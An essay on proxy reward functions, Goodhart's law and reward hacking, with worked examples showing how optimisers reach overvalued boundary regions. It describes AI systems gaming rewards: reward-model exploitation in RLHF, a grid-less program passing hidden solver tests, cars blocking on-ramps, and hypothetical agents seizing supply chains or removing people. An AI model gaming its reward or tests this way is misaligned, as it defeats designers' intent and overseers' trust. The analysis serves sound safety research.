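# Exploitable boundary regions in proxy reward functions: why an optimiser can be drawn to the edges of a reward

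## Proxy rewards, optimisers and the limits of what was checked

A proxy reward function is a score that stands in for something its designer wants but cannot measure directly. Engineers often use such scores to train or steer machine-learning systems. They give the score to an optimiser, a procedure that searches for inputs with high scores, and trust that a high score indicates a good result. They normally base that trust on checks of ordinary inputs, and may not have checked any inputs near the limits of what the score accepts, where a variable such as length takes an extreme value. If the score is too high there, a poor result can score as well as the best one, and an optimiser may return it.

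Suppose a school wants good writing, and a teacher there has marked several thousand essays, all between 300 and 800 words long. The true reward, R, is an essay's quality on whatever scale the school would endorse after careful thought. Nobody can measure R directly, so the school uses the teacher's mark as the proxy reward, R̂. The input domain is everything a pupil could hand in, including essays of ten words or 20,000 words. The base distribution is the mix of essays that pupils write before anyone tries to raise the marks. A 20,000-word essay is out-of-distribution, meaning that essays like it are rare or absent among those the teacher learned from and the school used to check the marking.

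Among essays of 300 to 800 words, the longer ones may well have been better, because pupils with more to say wrote more, so a teacher who came to reward length did no harm. If a pupil then handed in 20,000 words, the same habit could lead the teacher to give top marks to a ramble, and there would have been no sign of this problem in the school's records.

A human teacher would probably object to such an essay, but a scoring program returns a number for any input it can process. In work on language models, the most common scoring program is the reward model, a neural network that learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the method of the same name (RLHF for short), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and engineers then adjust the language model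 so that its answers score higher.

### Why agreement on average proves so little

An error in a proxy reward affects what an optimiser selects only if it changes which inputs score highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an extreme example of a harmless error, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its value is wrong everywhere, but it ranks every output correctly, just as a teacher who adds five marks to every essay doesn't change their ranking. The dangerous proxy is accurate on almost all inputs but scores a few far too high.

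Wahi also supplies a case small enough to check by hand. A system can produce five outputs, with these probabilities and rewards:

| Output | Probability under the base distribution | True reward R | Proxy reward R̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy reward is highest for output e, which turns up once in 200 draws from the base distribution and has a true reward about a third of the average. Across the whole distribution, the true reward averages 0.31, the proxy reward averages 0.30, and the correlation between them is 0.93. Most people would be happy to use the proxy based on those overall figures.

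Accuracy, the usual measure of reward models, does no better. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as the share of output pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward. The proxy in the table has an accuracy of about 94 per cent if the pairs come from the base distribution, leaving out pairs of identical outputs. The same proxy has an accuracy of 50 per cent, no better than chance, if all ten possible pairs count equally. This is why Razin and colleagues warn that a benchmark's accuracy figure may mislead when the model in training produces outputs substantially unlike the benchmark's.

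In Liu and colleagues' statistical account, the important quantity is the true reward lost at the output the optimiser selects. This loss can be large even when the reward model's average error over the comparison data is small. Training makes the problem worse by changing which outputs appear, so the reward model ends up scoring a different distribution of answers from the one it was fitted to. Its accuracy on the original distribution does not guarantee accuracy on the new one.

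Accuracy figures still have some value. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a set of tests for reward models, reports that scores on those tests strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several sampled answers. For RLHF training, it reports that it also matters whether the reward model and the language model come from the same model lineage. A benchmark can therefore help an engineer choose between reward models even if it contains no example of the one-in-200 output that a harder search would find.

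### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The British economist Charles Goodhart made the general observation in 1975, when he remarked about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant of four mechanisms behind that adage: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The first two matter here. A basketball club that drafts players on height alone suffers from regressional Goodhart, because height and skill are only loosely correlated and the tallest candidate is seldom the most skilled. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes beyond the range in which the correlation held, as with the 20,000-word essay. Regressional error is comparatively easy to correct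 because one can estimate how loose the correlation is and discount accordingly, but data from inside the range don't provide that estimate for the region outside it.

How bad the effect gets depends on how often large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare, Goodhart's law holds only weakly. If it instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the highest values of the measure, a higher measure goes with a lower goal.

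AI researchers call the resulting failure reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a learned reward from passing the visible test cases, manipulating the environment in which the tests run, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures, and it advises against combining these into one rate. An output that scores well because a reward model gives too much reward at the edge of its domain is a case of learned-reward exploitation.

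Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability; a language model is a policy whose actions are its answers. A proxy reward is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Formally, if J(π) is the expected true reward of a policy π and Ĵ(π) is its expected proxy reward, the proxy is hackable when the set contains two policies π and π′ such that Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J(π′) < J(π).

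In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen is not hackable, because switching from one set of rooms to another can never raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

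Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all randomised policies and for any non-constant true reward, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) recovers this theorem as a special case of a more general theory. Practically every proxy anyone would use is therefore hackable in this sense, which limits how much an engineer can learn from the label. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

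Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition of reward hacking that would pick out the cases people complain about. In a talk on the work, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) said that the informal idea does not specify what makes a reward a reasonable proxy or how badly a policy must do before its behaviour counts as hacking. The definition settles both by reference to a base policy, which represents the behaviour the designer had in mind or the behaviour that produced the training data. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

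One of their tests used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward was short total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. With ordinary human driving, both rewards rise together. When trained on speed alone, the self-driving cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward was about 25 times worse than under the base policy.

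The two definitions disagree about some ordinary cases. Suppose training raises a language model's average true reward from 40 to 70, and further training lowers it to 60 while the proxy keeps rising, a pattern seen in experiments with language models. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the drop from 70 to 60 shows that the proxy is hackable. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, no hacking has occurred, because 60 is still higher than 40. The definitions also disagree when a programmer mistakenly puts a minus sign in front of the true reward. The pair is then hackable under the first definition, but the reversed reward does not count as a proxy under the second.

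An overvalued edge may only tie with the intended optimum on the proxy. Moving from the best output to a bad one with the same score does not raise the proxy, so under the 2022 definition that move alone does not show that the proxy is hackable. Moving to the bad output from a very good one that scores slightly lower does raise the proxy, which makes it hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable if any policy with the highest proxy reward does worse than the base policy, which is the unoptimised system. Under this definition a tie is enough, provided the edge output is worse than the base policy's average.

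*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses "reward hacking" more loosely, for any case where the proxy greatly exceeds the true reward for some action in some situation. By this definition, the teacher's inflated mark for a 20,000-word essay is already hacking, even if no pupil ever writes one. The definition seems to describe the opportunity for hacking better than the act itself.

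### Three kinds of optimiser

Whether an opportunity of this sort leads to harm depends partly on how the optimiser searches.

Local gradient ascent adjusts a single input. It needs a proxy whose slope can be computed, such as a neural network, and an input that can vary continuously, such as the dimensions of a machine part. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Engineers fit a network to a fixed set of designs with known quality, then start from some design x and repeat the step x ← x + η∇R̂(x), where ∇R̂(x) is the direction in which the proxy rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. Each step uses only the slope at the current design, so the final design depends heavily on the starting point. If the good designs lie where data are thin, the search can move into out-of-distribution regions where the network is unreliable,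 as *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) notes.

Sampling candidates and keeping the best does not require the proxy's gradient. The simplest version, best-of-n, draws n candidates from the base distribution, scores each with the proxy and returns the highest scorer. For example, a language model might write sixteen answers to a question, and the user would see only the one that the reward model rates highest. This process does not change the language model, so every answer it returns is one that the untuned model could have written, though perhaps very rarely.

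Policy-gradient training changes the model in repeated cycles. In each cycle, the model produces outputs, the proxy scores them, and an update to the model's parameters shifts its output probabilities in the direction that raises expected proxy reward. The next cycle uses new outputs from the updated model. Proximal policy optimisation, which Liu and colleagues describe as dominant in early large-scale RLHF, keeps each update small. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, and an output that was extremely rare at the start can become routine.

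### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

Best-of-n and policy-gradient training both replace the base distribution with another one. The standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution π and a base distribution π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. For each output, one takes the ratio of its new probability to its old one and then the logarithm of that ratio; the KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the outputs that the new distribution produces. It is zero when nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A system that always returned output e from the table above would sit log 200, or about 5.3 nats, from its base distribution, whereas one that always returned the common output a would sit only 0.7 nats away. Best-of-n with sixteen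 draws moves at most about 1.8 nats, by a bound that Wahi takes from Ahmad Beirami and colleagues.

RLHF training commonly subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the proxy reward, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting policy, whatever the direction. Wahi illustrates this with three equally likely outputs, all with a true reward of 0. The proxy scores one of them at 1 and the others at 0. A policy that shifts most of its probability to one of the correctly scored outputs moves 0.28 nats, and its undeserved reward falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another policy moves only 0.013 nats towards the overvalued output, and its undeserved reward rises to 0.40.

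## A one-dimensional proxy whose edges tie with the intended optimum

A reward over a single number can show how an optimiser ends up at an edge, and when it doesn't. The example is invented, and no real system uses it. Think of x as the setting of a dial that turns from −1 to 1, with true reward

R(x) = 1 − x².

The best setting is 0, which is worth 1, and both ends of the dial are worth 0. A setting picked uniformly at random is worth 2/3 on average, because x² averages 1/3 over the domain.

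The proxy equals R when |x| is below 0.9 and adds an edge bonus to R when |x| is 0.9 or more. The bonus therefore applies in two outer strips, each 0.1 long, which make up 10 per cent of the dial's length of 2. A designer who compared the proxy with R only at settings between −0.9 and 0.9 would have found no error.

Mathematical treatments of Goodhart's law more often add independent random noise to the true reward. A commenter on one of these, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, objects that independence seems implausible, since the usual worry is a proxy that behaves differently in different domains. An error confined to one region fits that worry better. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar proxy, which equalled the true reward for most responses but reversed its ordering among the top scorers. The dial's error instead depends on where the input lies,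 whatever its score.

The outcome depends on the shape of the bonus. The results below use a uniform base distribution to keep the arithmetic simple. A bell-shaped distribution would put fewer draws near the ends, and extra dimensions would put more of the domain near its boundary.

### A ramp that ties with the centre

Let the bonus grow steadily across each strip:

R̂(x) = R(x) + 10·max(0, |x| − 0.9).

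At x = 1 the true reward is 0 and the bonus is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the proxy gives 1. It also gives 1 at x = −1 and at the centre, where there is no bonus, so the two worst settings tie with the best one for the top score.

Best-of-n nevertheless returns a central setting almost every time. At a distance c from the centre, the score is c² below the maximum, so an error of 0.1 costs only 0.01. At a distance u from either end, the score is

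1 − (1 − u)² + 10(0.1 − u) = 1 − 8u − u²,

so being 0.1 away costs 0.81. Settings that score within 0.01 of the maximum fill 10 per cent of the domain around the centre but only about 0.125 per cent at the two ends combined, a ratio of 80 to 1. If the margin shrinks to 0.0001, the ratio grows to 800 to 1.

The edge's chance of winning follows from the same two distances. Let c be the distance from 0 of the most central of n draws. A draw near an end beats it only by landing within about c²/8 of that end, and the two slivers where this happens make up a share c²/8 of the domain. About nc²/8 of the draws land there on average. Over many repetitions c² averages roughly 2/n², so the edge wins with probability of about

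n × (2/n²) / 8 = 1/(4n).

The formula gives 0.25 per cent for a hundred draws and 2.5 per cent for ten, where exact integration gives 2.1 per cent. A single random draw lands in a strip 10 per cent of the time, so selecting on this flawed proxy makes the edge less likely than drawing at random.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. One of its theorems covers the case where correct and incorrect answers have the same score ceiling. The outcome then depends on how fast each side's best draw approaches that ceiling as n grows. On the dial, the best central draw falls short of it by order 1/n² and the best edge draw by order 8/n. Putting those rates into the theorem gives 1/(4n) again.

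### A flat bonus

If the proxy now gives exactly 1 throughout both strips and R elsewhere, the maximum is still 1 and the centre still attains it. But a draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being exactly 0, so every central draw scores slightly less than 1 and any draw from a strip scores higher.

Best-of-n therefore returns an edge setting unless all n draws miss the strips, which gives the edge a probability of 1 − 0.9ⁿ. It passes one half at seven draws, reaches 65 per cent at ten and 99 per cent at 44. If several draws land in the strips they tie, and a random choice among them has a mean true reward of

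1 − (1 − 0.9³)/(3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.097.

The average over all outcomes rises from 0.667 with one draw to 0.719 with two, because the second draw often improves on the first within the accurate region. It then falls to 0.654 with four draws, which is worse than taking a setting at random, and to 0.41 with ten. The proxy's correlation with R under the base distribution is 0.51, so under Laidlaw and colleagues' definitions it counts as a proxy and best-of-four is already reward hacking.

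Pass/fail tests produce flat tops of this kind because every program that passes gets the same mark. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, found one while auditing hidden tests for a fluid-dynamics solver. A 134-line program that had no grid evaluated formulas printed in the task's specification and reported a hard-coded zero for a diagnostic that the tests did not verify. It passed in full once its output used the right name for one field. Further sampling cannot separate such a program from a genuine solver, because neither can score higher than a full pass.

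Tests differ from the dial in that correct programs also pass, and the probability of sampling one is more than zero. To mimic this, let the proxy also give 1 wherever |x| is at most 0.3. Good settings with full marks then fill 30 per cent of the domain and bad ones 10 per cent, so when at least one draw gets full marks, the edge wins a quarter of the time, regardless of the number of draws. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the general rule for a system that keeps sampling until a checker accepts an answer: the chance that the accepted answer is correct approaches the share of correct answers among those the checker would accept. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that wrong programs which pass their unit tests limit what resampling can achieve, and that the best number of attempts is often small, as it is for the dial with flat strips and a smooth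 centre, where the best number is two.

### A ramp that is slightly too tall

The third proxy uses the first ramp with a slope of 10.1 instead of 10. The ends now score 1.01, so the proxy's only maxima are the two worst settings on the dial, and best-of-n must eventually select one of them.

Random search takes many draws to find a setting that scores above 1. A setting at distance u from an end scores 1.01 − 8.1u − u², which exceeds 1 only if u is below about 0.00123, and such settings make up 0.12 per cent of the domain. The chance that at least one of n draws lands there is 1 − (1 − 0.00123)ⁿ, which reaches one half at about n = 560 and 99 per cent at about 3,700.

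Until then the taller ramp looks much like the tied one. The edge's share of winners falls from 10 per cent with a single draw to about 3 per cent with around a dozen, then starts to climb. Mean true reward peaks at 0.96 with just under 20 draws. A team that tried every number of draws up to sixteen would see the results improve at each step. They couldn't detect the problem from the correlation with R either, which is 0.80 for the taller ramp and 0.81 for the tied one.

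The table gives the probability that best-of-n returns a setting from a strip, followed by the mean true reward.

| Draws | Tied ramp | Flat bonus | Taller ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%; 0.67 | 10%; 0.67 | 10%; 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.1%; 0.97 | 65%; 0.41 | 3.3%; 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.25%; 1.00 | over 99.9%; 0.10 | 12%; 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.025%; 1.00 | over 99.9%; 0.10 | 71%; 0.29 |

An identity that Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use in *Whether or Where?* accounts for the whole table. Rank all inputs by proxy reward, let u be the fraction of the base distribution that scores lower than a given input, and let Q(u) be the average true reward at that rank. The mean true reward of best-of-n is then

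∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is the probability density of the winner's rank, and it concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. With 64 draws, nearly half the winners come from the top 1 per cent of scores. Gui and colleagues show that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores can have little effect until n approaches 1/δ, which is about 810 for the taller ramp. They also prove that the curve of true reward against n can't change direction more often than Q does. For the flat bonus and the taller ramp, Q rises and then drops once, so true reward has a single peak.

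The formula uses only ranks, so the ramp's height matters only through the share of the domain it lifts above the centre. A ramp that peaked at 2 would lift 5.5 per cent of the domain above the centre, and 12 draws would give about even odds. A taller ramp could never lift more than the strips' 10 per cent, so best-of-n would need at least seven draws for better than even odds, however large the bonus.

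### Climbing from a random start

Local gradient ascent follows the local slope, regardless of how many other settings score well. Suppose it starts at a uniformly random setting, takes small steps uphill on the proxy, and stops if it hits an end of the dial. Between −0.9 and 0.9 the proxy rises towards 0, so a search that starts there goes to 0. In the strips, both ramps rise outwards, so a search that starts there goes to an end. The flat bonus has no slope, so a search that starts on it never moves.

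Gradient ascent reaches the centre 90 per cent of the time with all three proxies. Its mean true reward is 0.90 with either ramp and 0.91 with the flat bonus. This is far better than best-of-ten on the flat bonus. It is a little worse than best-of-ten on the ramps, because the ramps draw in every run that starts in the strips, while sampling gets a high proxy reward only near their tips.

In a discussion titled *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart*, one contributor compares local search to rain falling on the United States. Water is much more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, even though Death Valley is lower, because far more land drains to the river. Random sampling would find equal areas equally often. Another contributor points out the opposite danger, that local search will reach a false peak with a broad base and a narrow top more often than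 random draws will. The taller ramp is a mild example, since ten per cent of starts climb it but only 0.12 per cent of random draws score higher than the centre.

The difference becomes serious if an engineer runs several climbs and keeps the highest scorer, a common precaution against poor starting points. On the taller ramp, the edge wins if even one climb starts in a strip, which again has probability 1 − 0.9ᵏ for k climbs. Seven climbs give better than even odds of a worthless setting. Reaching those odds with plain draws takes about 560 of them, though each climb takes many steps.

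An experiment in the same discussion suggests caution about ranking the two methods in general. A small neural network served as the true reward, and a second network, fitted to 50 points from the first, served as the proxy. At equal proxy scores, points that had gone through 50 gradient steps had lower true reward than points found at random. When the experimenters fitted the second network to match the first one's slopes instead of its values, the result reversed. Neither result is much evidence about policy-gradient training, because both concern moving single points.

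### Why a tie settles so little

The tied ramp and the flat bonus both give the centre and the ends a score of exactly 1, but best-of-100 returns the centre with the tied ramp and the edge with the flat bonus. The results differ because the two proxies have different shapes just below their maximum.

The search procedure alone can also decide the outcome. Suppose a program tries 21 settings on the tied ramp, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In exact arithmetic, −1, 0 and 1 tie for the highest score. If the program chooses among them at random, it returns a worthless setting two times in three. If it scans from left to right and keeps the first maximum, it returns −1 every time. Repeated gradient climbs favour the edge because a climb towards an end reaches it exactly, while a climb towards the centre gets ever closer without reaching it and so scores slightly less.

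Some sampling methods favour high-scoring inputs without always choosing the highest. A standard one returns each input with probability proportional to exp(R̂(x)/T), where a smaller T means a stronger preference for high scores. *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum* (2021) restates a 1980 theorem about how probability divides among tied optima as T shrinks to zero. For one variable, each smooth peak receives probability inversely proportional to the square root of its curvature, so a peak with four times the curvature of another receives half as much probability. *Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles* (2025) notes that the split is equal only when the curvatures are equal.

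The theorem covers rounded peaks inside the domain, but the ends of the dial are corners, so we integrate directly, which is easy here. On the tied ramp, the centre has weight √(πT) and the two ends have a combined weight of T/4. The ends' share of the total is 1.4 per cent at T = 0.01 and approaches zero as T does. The flat strips have a constant weight of 0.2 while the centre's weight shrinks, so their share rises from 53 per cent at T = 0.01 to 92 per cent at T = 0.0001.

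### What makes a boundary region exploitable

The dial example suggests that a boundary region is exploitable by a particular optimiser if its inputs are extreme, the designer has checked few or none of them, the proxy overvalues some of them enough to rival the best ordinary inputs, and the optimiser can reach those overvalued inputs in practice. Removing each condition in turn shows why it is needed.

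Moving the flat bonus inwards, to the settings where |x| lies between 0.45 and 0.55, removes the first feature, that the inputs are extreme. These settings also fill 10 per cent of the domain, so best-of-ten still returns one of them 65 per cent of the time, but the damage is much smaller because their average true reward is 0.75 instead of 0.097. An error among ordinary inputs can also be severe. Wahi pairs the five-output example with a second proxy that gives its highest score, 0.90, to output a, which is worthless and makes up half of the base distribution. Best-of-four then returns output a 94 per cent of the time. This is reward hacking without an edge, and almost any spot check would expose it because about half of the outputs sampled from the base distribution show the error.

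The designer of the dial missed the flat bonus by testing only between −0.9 and 0.9. If the designer had compared the proxy with R at 50 random settings from the whole domain, the chance of missing both strips would have been 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Just one setting in either strip would have revealed an error of at least 0.81. The proxy would still overvalue the strips at the edges, but the designer could correct it before anyone optimised it. Real checks are harder to spread so evenly, because inputs near the limits may be rare and the true reward may be hard to measure.

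Overvaluing the edges matters only if it raises their scores enough to compete with the centre. With no bonus, the strips score at most 0.19, so best-of-n returns one of their settings only if every draw lands there, which has a one in ten billion chance with ten draws. A ramp that peaks at 0.5 overvalues the ends by 0.5, but every setting within about 0.707 of the centre still outscores it. An edge setting can then be chosen only if all ten draws fall outside that range, which happens about five times in a million. An audit that reported only the size of the error would rate this ramp as half as bad as the tied one, even though it almost never leads best-of-n to choose an edge setting.

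Whether the optimiser can reach the region depends on the base distribution, the number of draws and the search method. If the base distribution never produces a setting beyond 0.8, best-of-n cannot return an edge under any of the three proxies. On the taller ramp, ten draws have a 1.2 per cent chance of including a setting that scores above the centre, and a thousand draws have a 71 per cent chance. A single gradient climb from 0.5 never reaches such a setting. Wahi's first proxy behaves similarly, because it overvalues an output that has a one-in-200 chance of appearing in each draw. Under best-of-n, true reward rises to 0.68 at eight draws. The rare output has even odds of being returned at about 140 draws, and with enough draws true reward falls to that output's value of 0.10.

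## Why the highest score so often lies at an extreme

The dial's edge bonus was an assumption that kept the arithmetic easy. Real proxies favour extremes for other reasons. A proxy may leave out something that matters, a learned scorer's output may keep rising in regions where it has no training data, and designers sometimes add a bonus for unusual inputs. Some problems also have a best solution that really is extreme, and in those cases going to the edge is correct.

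Geometry explains part of the pattern. If each of D variables runs from 0 to 1, the share of the domain within 0.05 of at least one limit is 1 − 0.9ᴰ, which is 10 per cent for one variable, 27 per cent for three and 88 per cent for twenty. So if the best setting of twenty variables were located at random, at least one variable would probably be close to its limit. One extreme value among many variables is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but if most of them were at their limits at once, there would have to be another explanation.

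### A term that the proxy leaves out

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* (2016) proposes that, for most goals people might try to write down or teach, the highest-scoring outcome lies at an edge of the space of solutions and looks bizarre to whoever set the goal. In one example, Bill Hibbard had suggested giving an AI the goal of making people smile, learned from pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that this would produce a universe full of molecule-sized smiley faces. The goal rewards the number of smiles and sets no minimum size, and a given amount of matter yields more smiles if each is smaller.

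The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimises it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This doesn't always happen, because an optimiser has a reason to move a variable its objective ignores only if moving it helps with something the objective includes.

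*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how a resource limit can push the optimum of a proxy to an extreme. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, and increasing any of them uses more of a shared resource. The proxy includes only some of these attributes. If an omitted attribute is above its minimum, lowering it slightly frees some of the resource, which can then raise an attribute that the proxy includes. Because this increases the proxy score, a state cannot be optimal while any omitted attribute is above its minimum. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute therefore ends at its minimum.

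Their running example is a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

Suppose, for example, that the service starts at 1 on both revenue and engagement and at 7 on each of the other two attributes, for a total of 16, and that no attribute can fall below 0. As optimisation raises revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two, total utility first rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the other two at 0. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

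This proxy measures revenue and engagement correctly at every stage, with no added bonus. It overvalues the final state only because it leaves out what the service gave up to get there. Whether the result is bad depends on where the service began. If every attribute had started at 1, the same final state would be an improvement from 4 to 14.1, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that driving the omitted attributes to their minimum may be optimal. They also prove that, under further conditions, the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

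In a version of the sorcerer's apprentice story, Yudkowsky describes an agent that has to fill a cauldron and floods the workplace because its goal counts every extra bucket. He argues that the obvious repairs fail. If the designer forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other agents that move the water instead. If the designer changes the score to 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise, refilling it repeatedly still raises the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. Accepting any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999 doesn't rule out the flood either, because some step in the agent's planning may rank the acceptable plans by another quantity, such as the disk space they need, and put the flood first.

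These thought experiments are about agents with a very wide range of options, and Yudkowsky says the problem is much less severe for less advanced agents. A system that can only choose among a few hundred sensible plans can't choose one that causes a flood.

### Do most formal goals have extreme optima?

Yudkowsky's hypothesis is about "most" goals, but nobody has counted how many goals it holds for. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an apparent counterexample to Russell's remark. If an AI's goal is to make 15 widgets, and its factory already makes 15 by efficient but ordinary methods, the AI would seem to have no reason to do anything unusual.

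The essay answers that the world is uncertain. If v is the number of widgets and the score is −(v − 15)², the expected score is

−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

Once average production is 15, the only way to raise the score is to reduce the variance, and the lowest possible variance, zero, is an extreme. The essay suggests that an AI might reduce the variance by building excess capacity, taking control of its supply chain and removing people who could get in the way.

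The reply is correct about the formula, but it ignores the effort that control takes. Suppose production has a standard deviation of 2, so that perfect control would gain 4 points. Suppose also that e units of effort cut the variance to 4/(1 + e), and the score deducts c points per unit. If c is 0, more effort always raises the score. If c is 1, the best amount is one unit, and if c is 0.01, it is 19 units. Any positive penalty makes the best amount finite, but that amount can be large when the penalty is small.

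This is the best reason to doubt the word "most". A goal that penalises what its pursuit uses up can have its optimum well inside the domain, so the argument supports a narrower claim about goals that omit such penalties. Yudkowsky could respond that human values are too complex for anyone to list all the penalties needed, which is one of the hypothesis's stated premises. The dispute then depends on how many of the important penalties a designer can include in a particular application. Including them seems manageable for a widget factory with a fixed set of machines and much less so for an agent that can act anywhere.

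*AGI is likely to be cautious* raises a different objection, that an optimiser drives unconstrained variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly. Ignorance may well make drastic plans less attractive, since they can go wrong. But in the widget example, uncertainty is the reason for seeking more control, so the objection isn't conclusive.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives formal conditions under which virtually any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. To avoid this without limiting the agent's capabilities, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Limiting those capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results, much as true reward on the dial peaked at a moderate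 number of draws. The paper's model treats outcomes as a list with no distances between them, so no outcome counts as an edge. The result therefore addresses whether the top-scoring outcome is bad, but not whether it is extreme.

### A fitted curve beyond its last data point

The recommendation service's proxy was accurate about the quantities it measured, but a learned proxy can be wrong even about those when an input falls outside the range of its training data. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides into two types.

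In a change in regime, the relationship is different outside the observed range. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit. Someone who learned in ordinary weather how damage rises with measured speed would then underestimate the damage from a storm. In model insufficiency, the relationship stays the same, but the fitted model is too simple to capture it. A low-degree polynomial, such as a straight line, may fit well in the observed range because the terms it lacks are small there. Selecting for high scores then leads to inputs where those terms are large.

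Suppose the school with the essay marks trains a scoring program on the teacher's marks, and that these equal the true quality, on average, at each length. With L for length in hundreds of words, let true quality be 16L − L² up to 1,600 words and 0 beyond. The averages at 300, 400, 500, 600, 700 and 800 words are then 39, 48, 55, 60, 63 and 64. Quality peaks at 800 words and then falls, but no essay in the data is long enough to show the fall.

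A straight line fitted to these six averages by least squares is

R̂ = 27.3 + 5L.

The proxy is never wrong by more than 3.4 marks within the data, and its correlation with the averages is 0.96. But it adds five marks for every extra hundred words, with no upper limit.

A more flexible model would remove the errors within the data but not necessarily the problem. Many neural networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, each of which outputs 0 until its input reaches a threshold and then rises in a straight line. A small network of five such units fits all six averages exactly:

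R̂ = 39 + 9·max(0, L − 3) − 2·[max(0, L − 4) + max(0, L − 5) + max(0, L − 6) + max(0, L − 7)].

The score's slope falls from 9 marks per hundred words to 7, 5, 3 and finally 1 as each unit switches on. No more units switch on after 700 words, so the score keeps rising by one mark per hundred words without limit.

| Length in words | True quality | Straight line | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 55 | 52.3 | 55 |
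| 800 | 64 | 67.3 | 64 |
| 1,200 | 48 | 87.3 | 68 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 107.3 | 72 |
| 4,400 | 0 | 247.3 | 100 |

Adding a sixth unit, −3·max(0, L − 8), would make the network's score fall by two marks per hundred words after 800, instead of rising, without changing any score within the data. Both networks have zero error on the data, so the data alone give no reason to prefer one to the other. Along a straight path out of its data, any finite ReLU network has a last kink, after which its score rises or falls at a constant rate or stays level.

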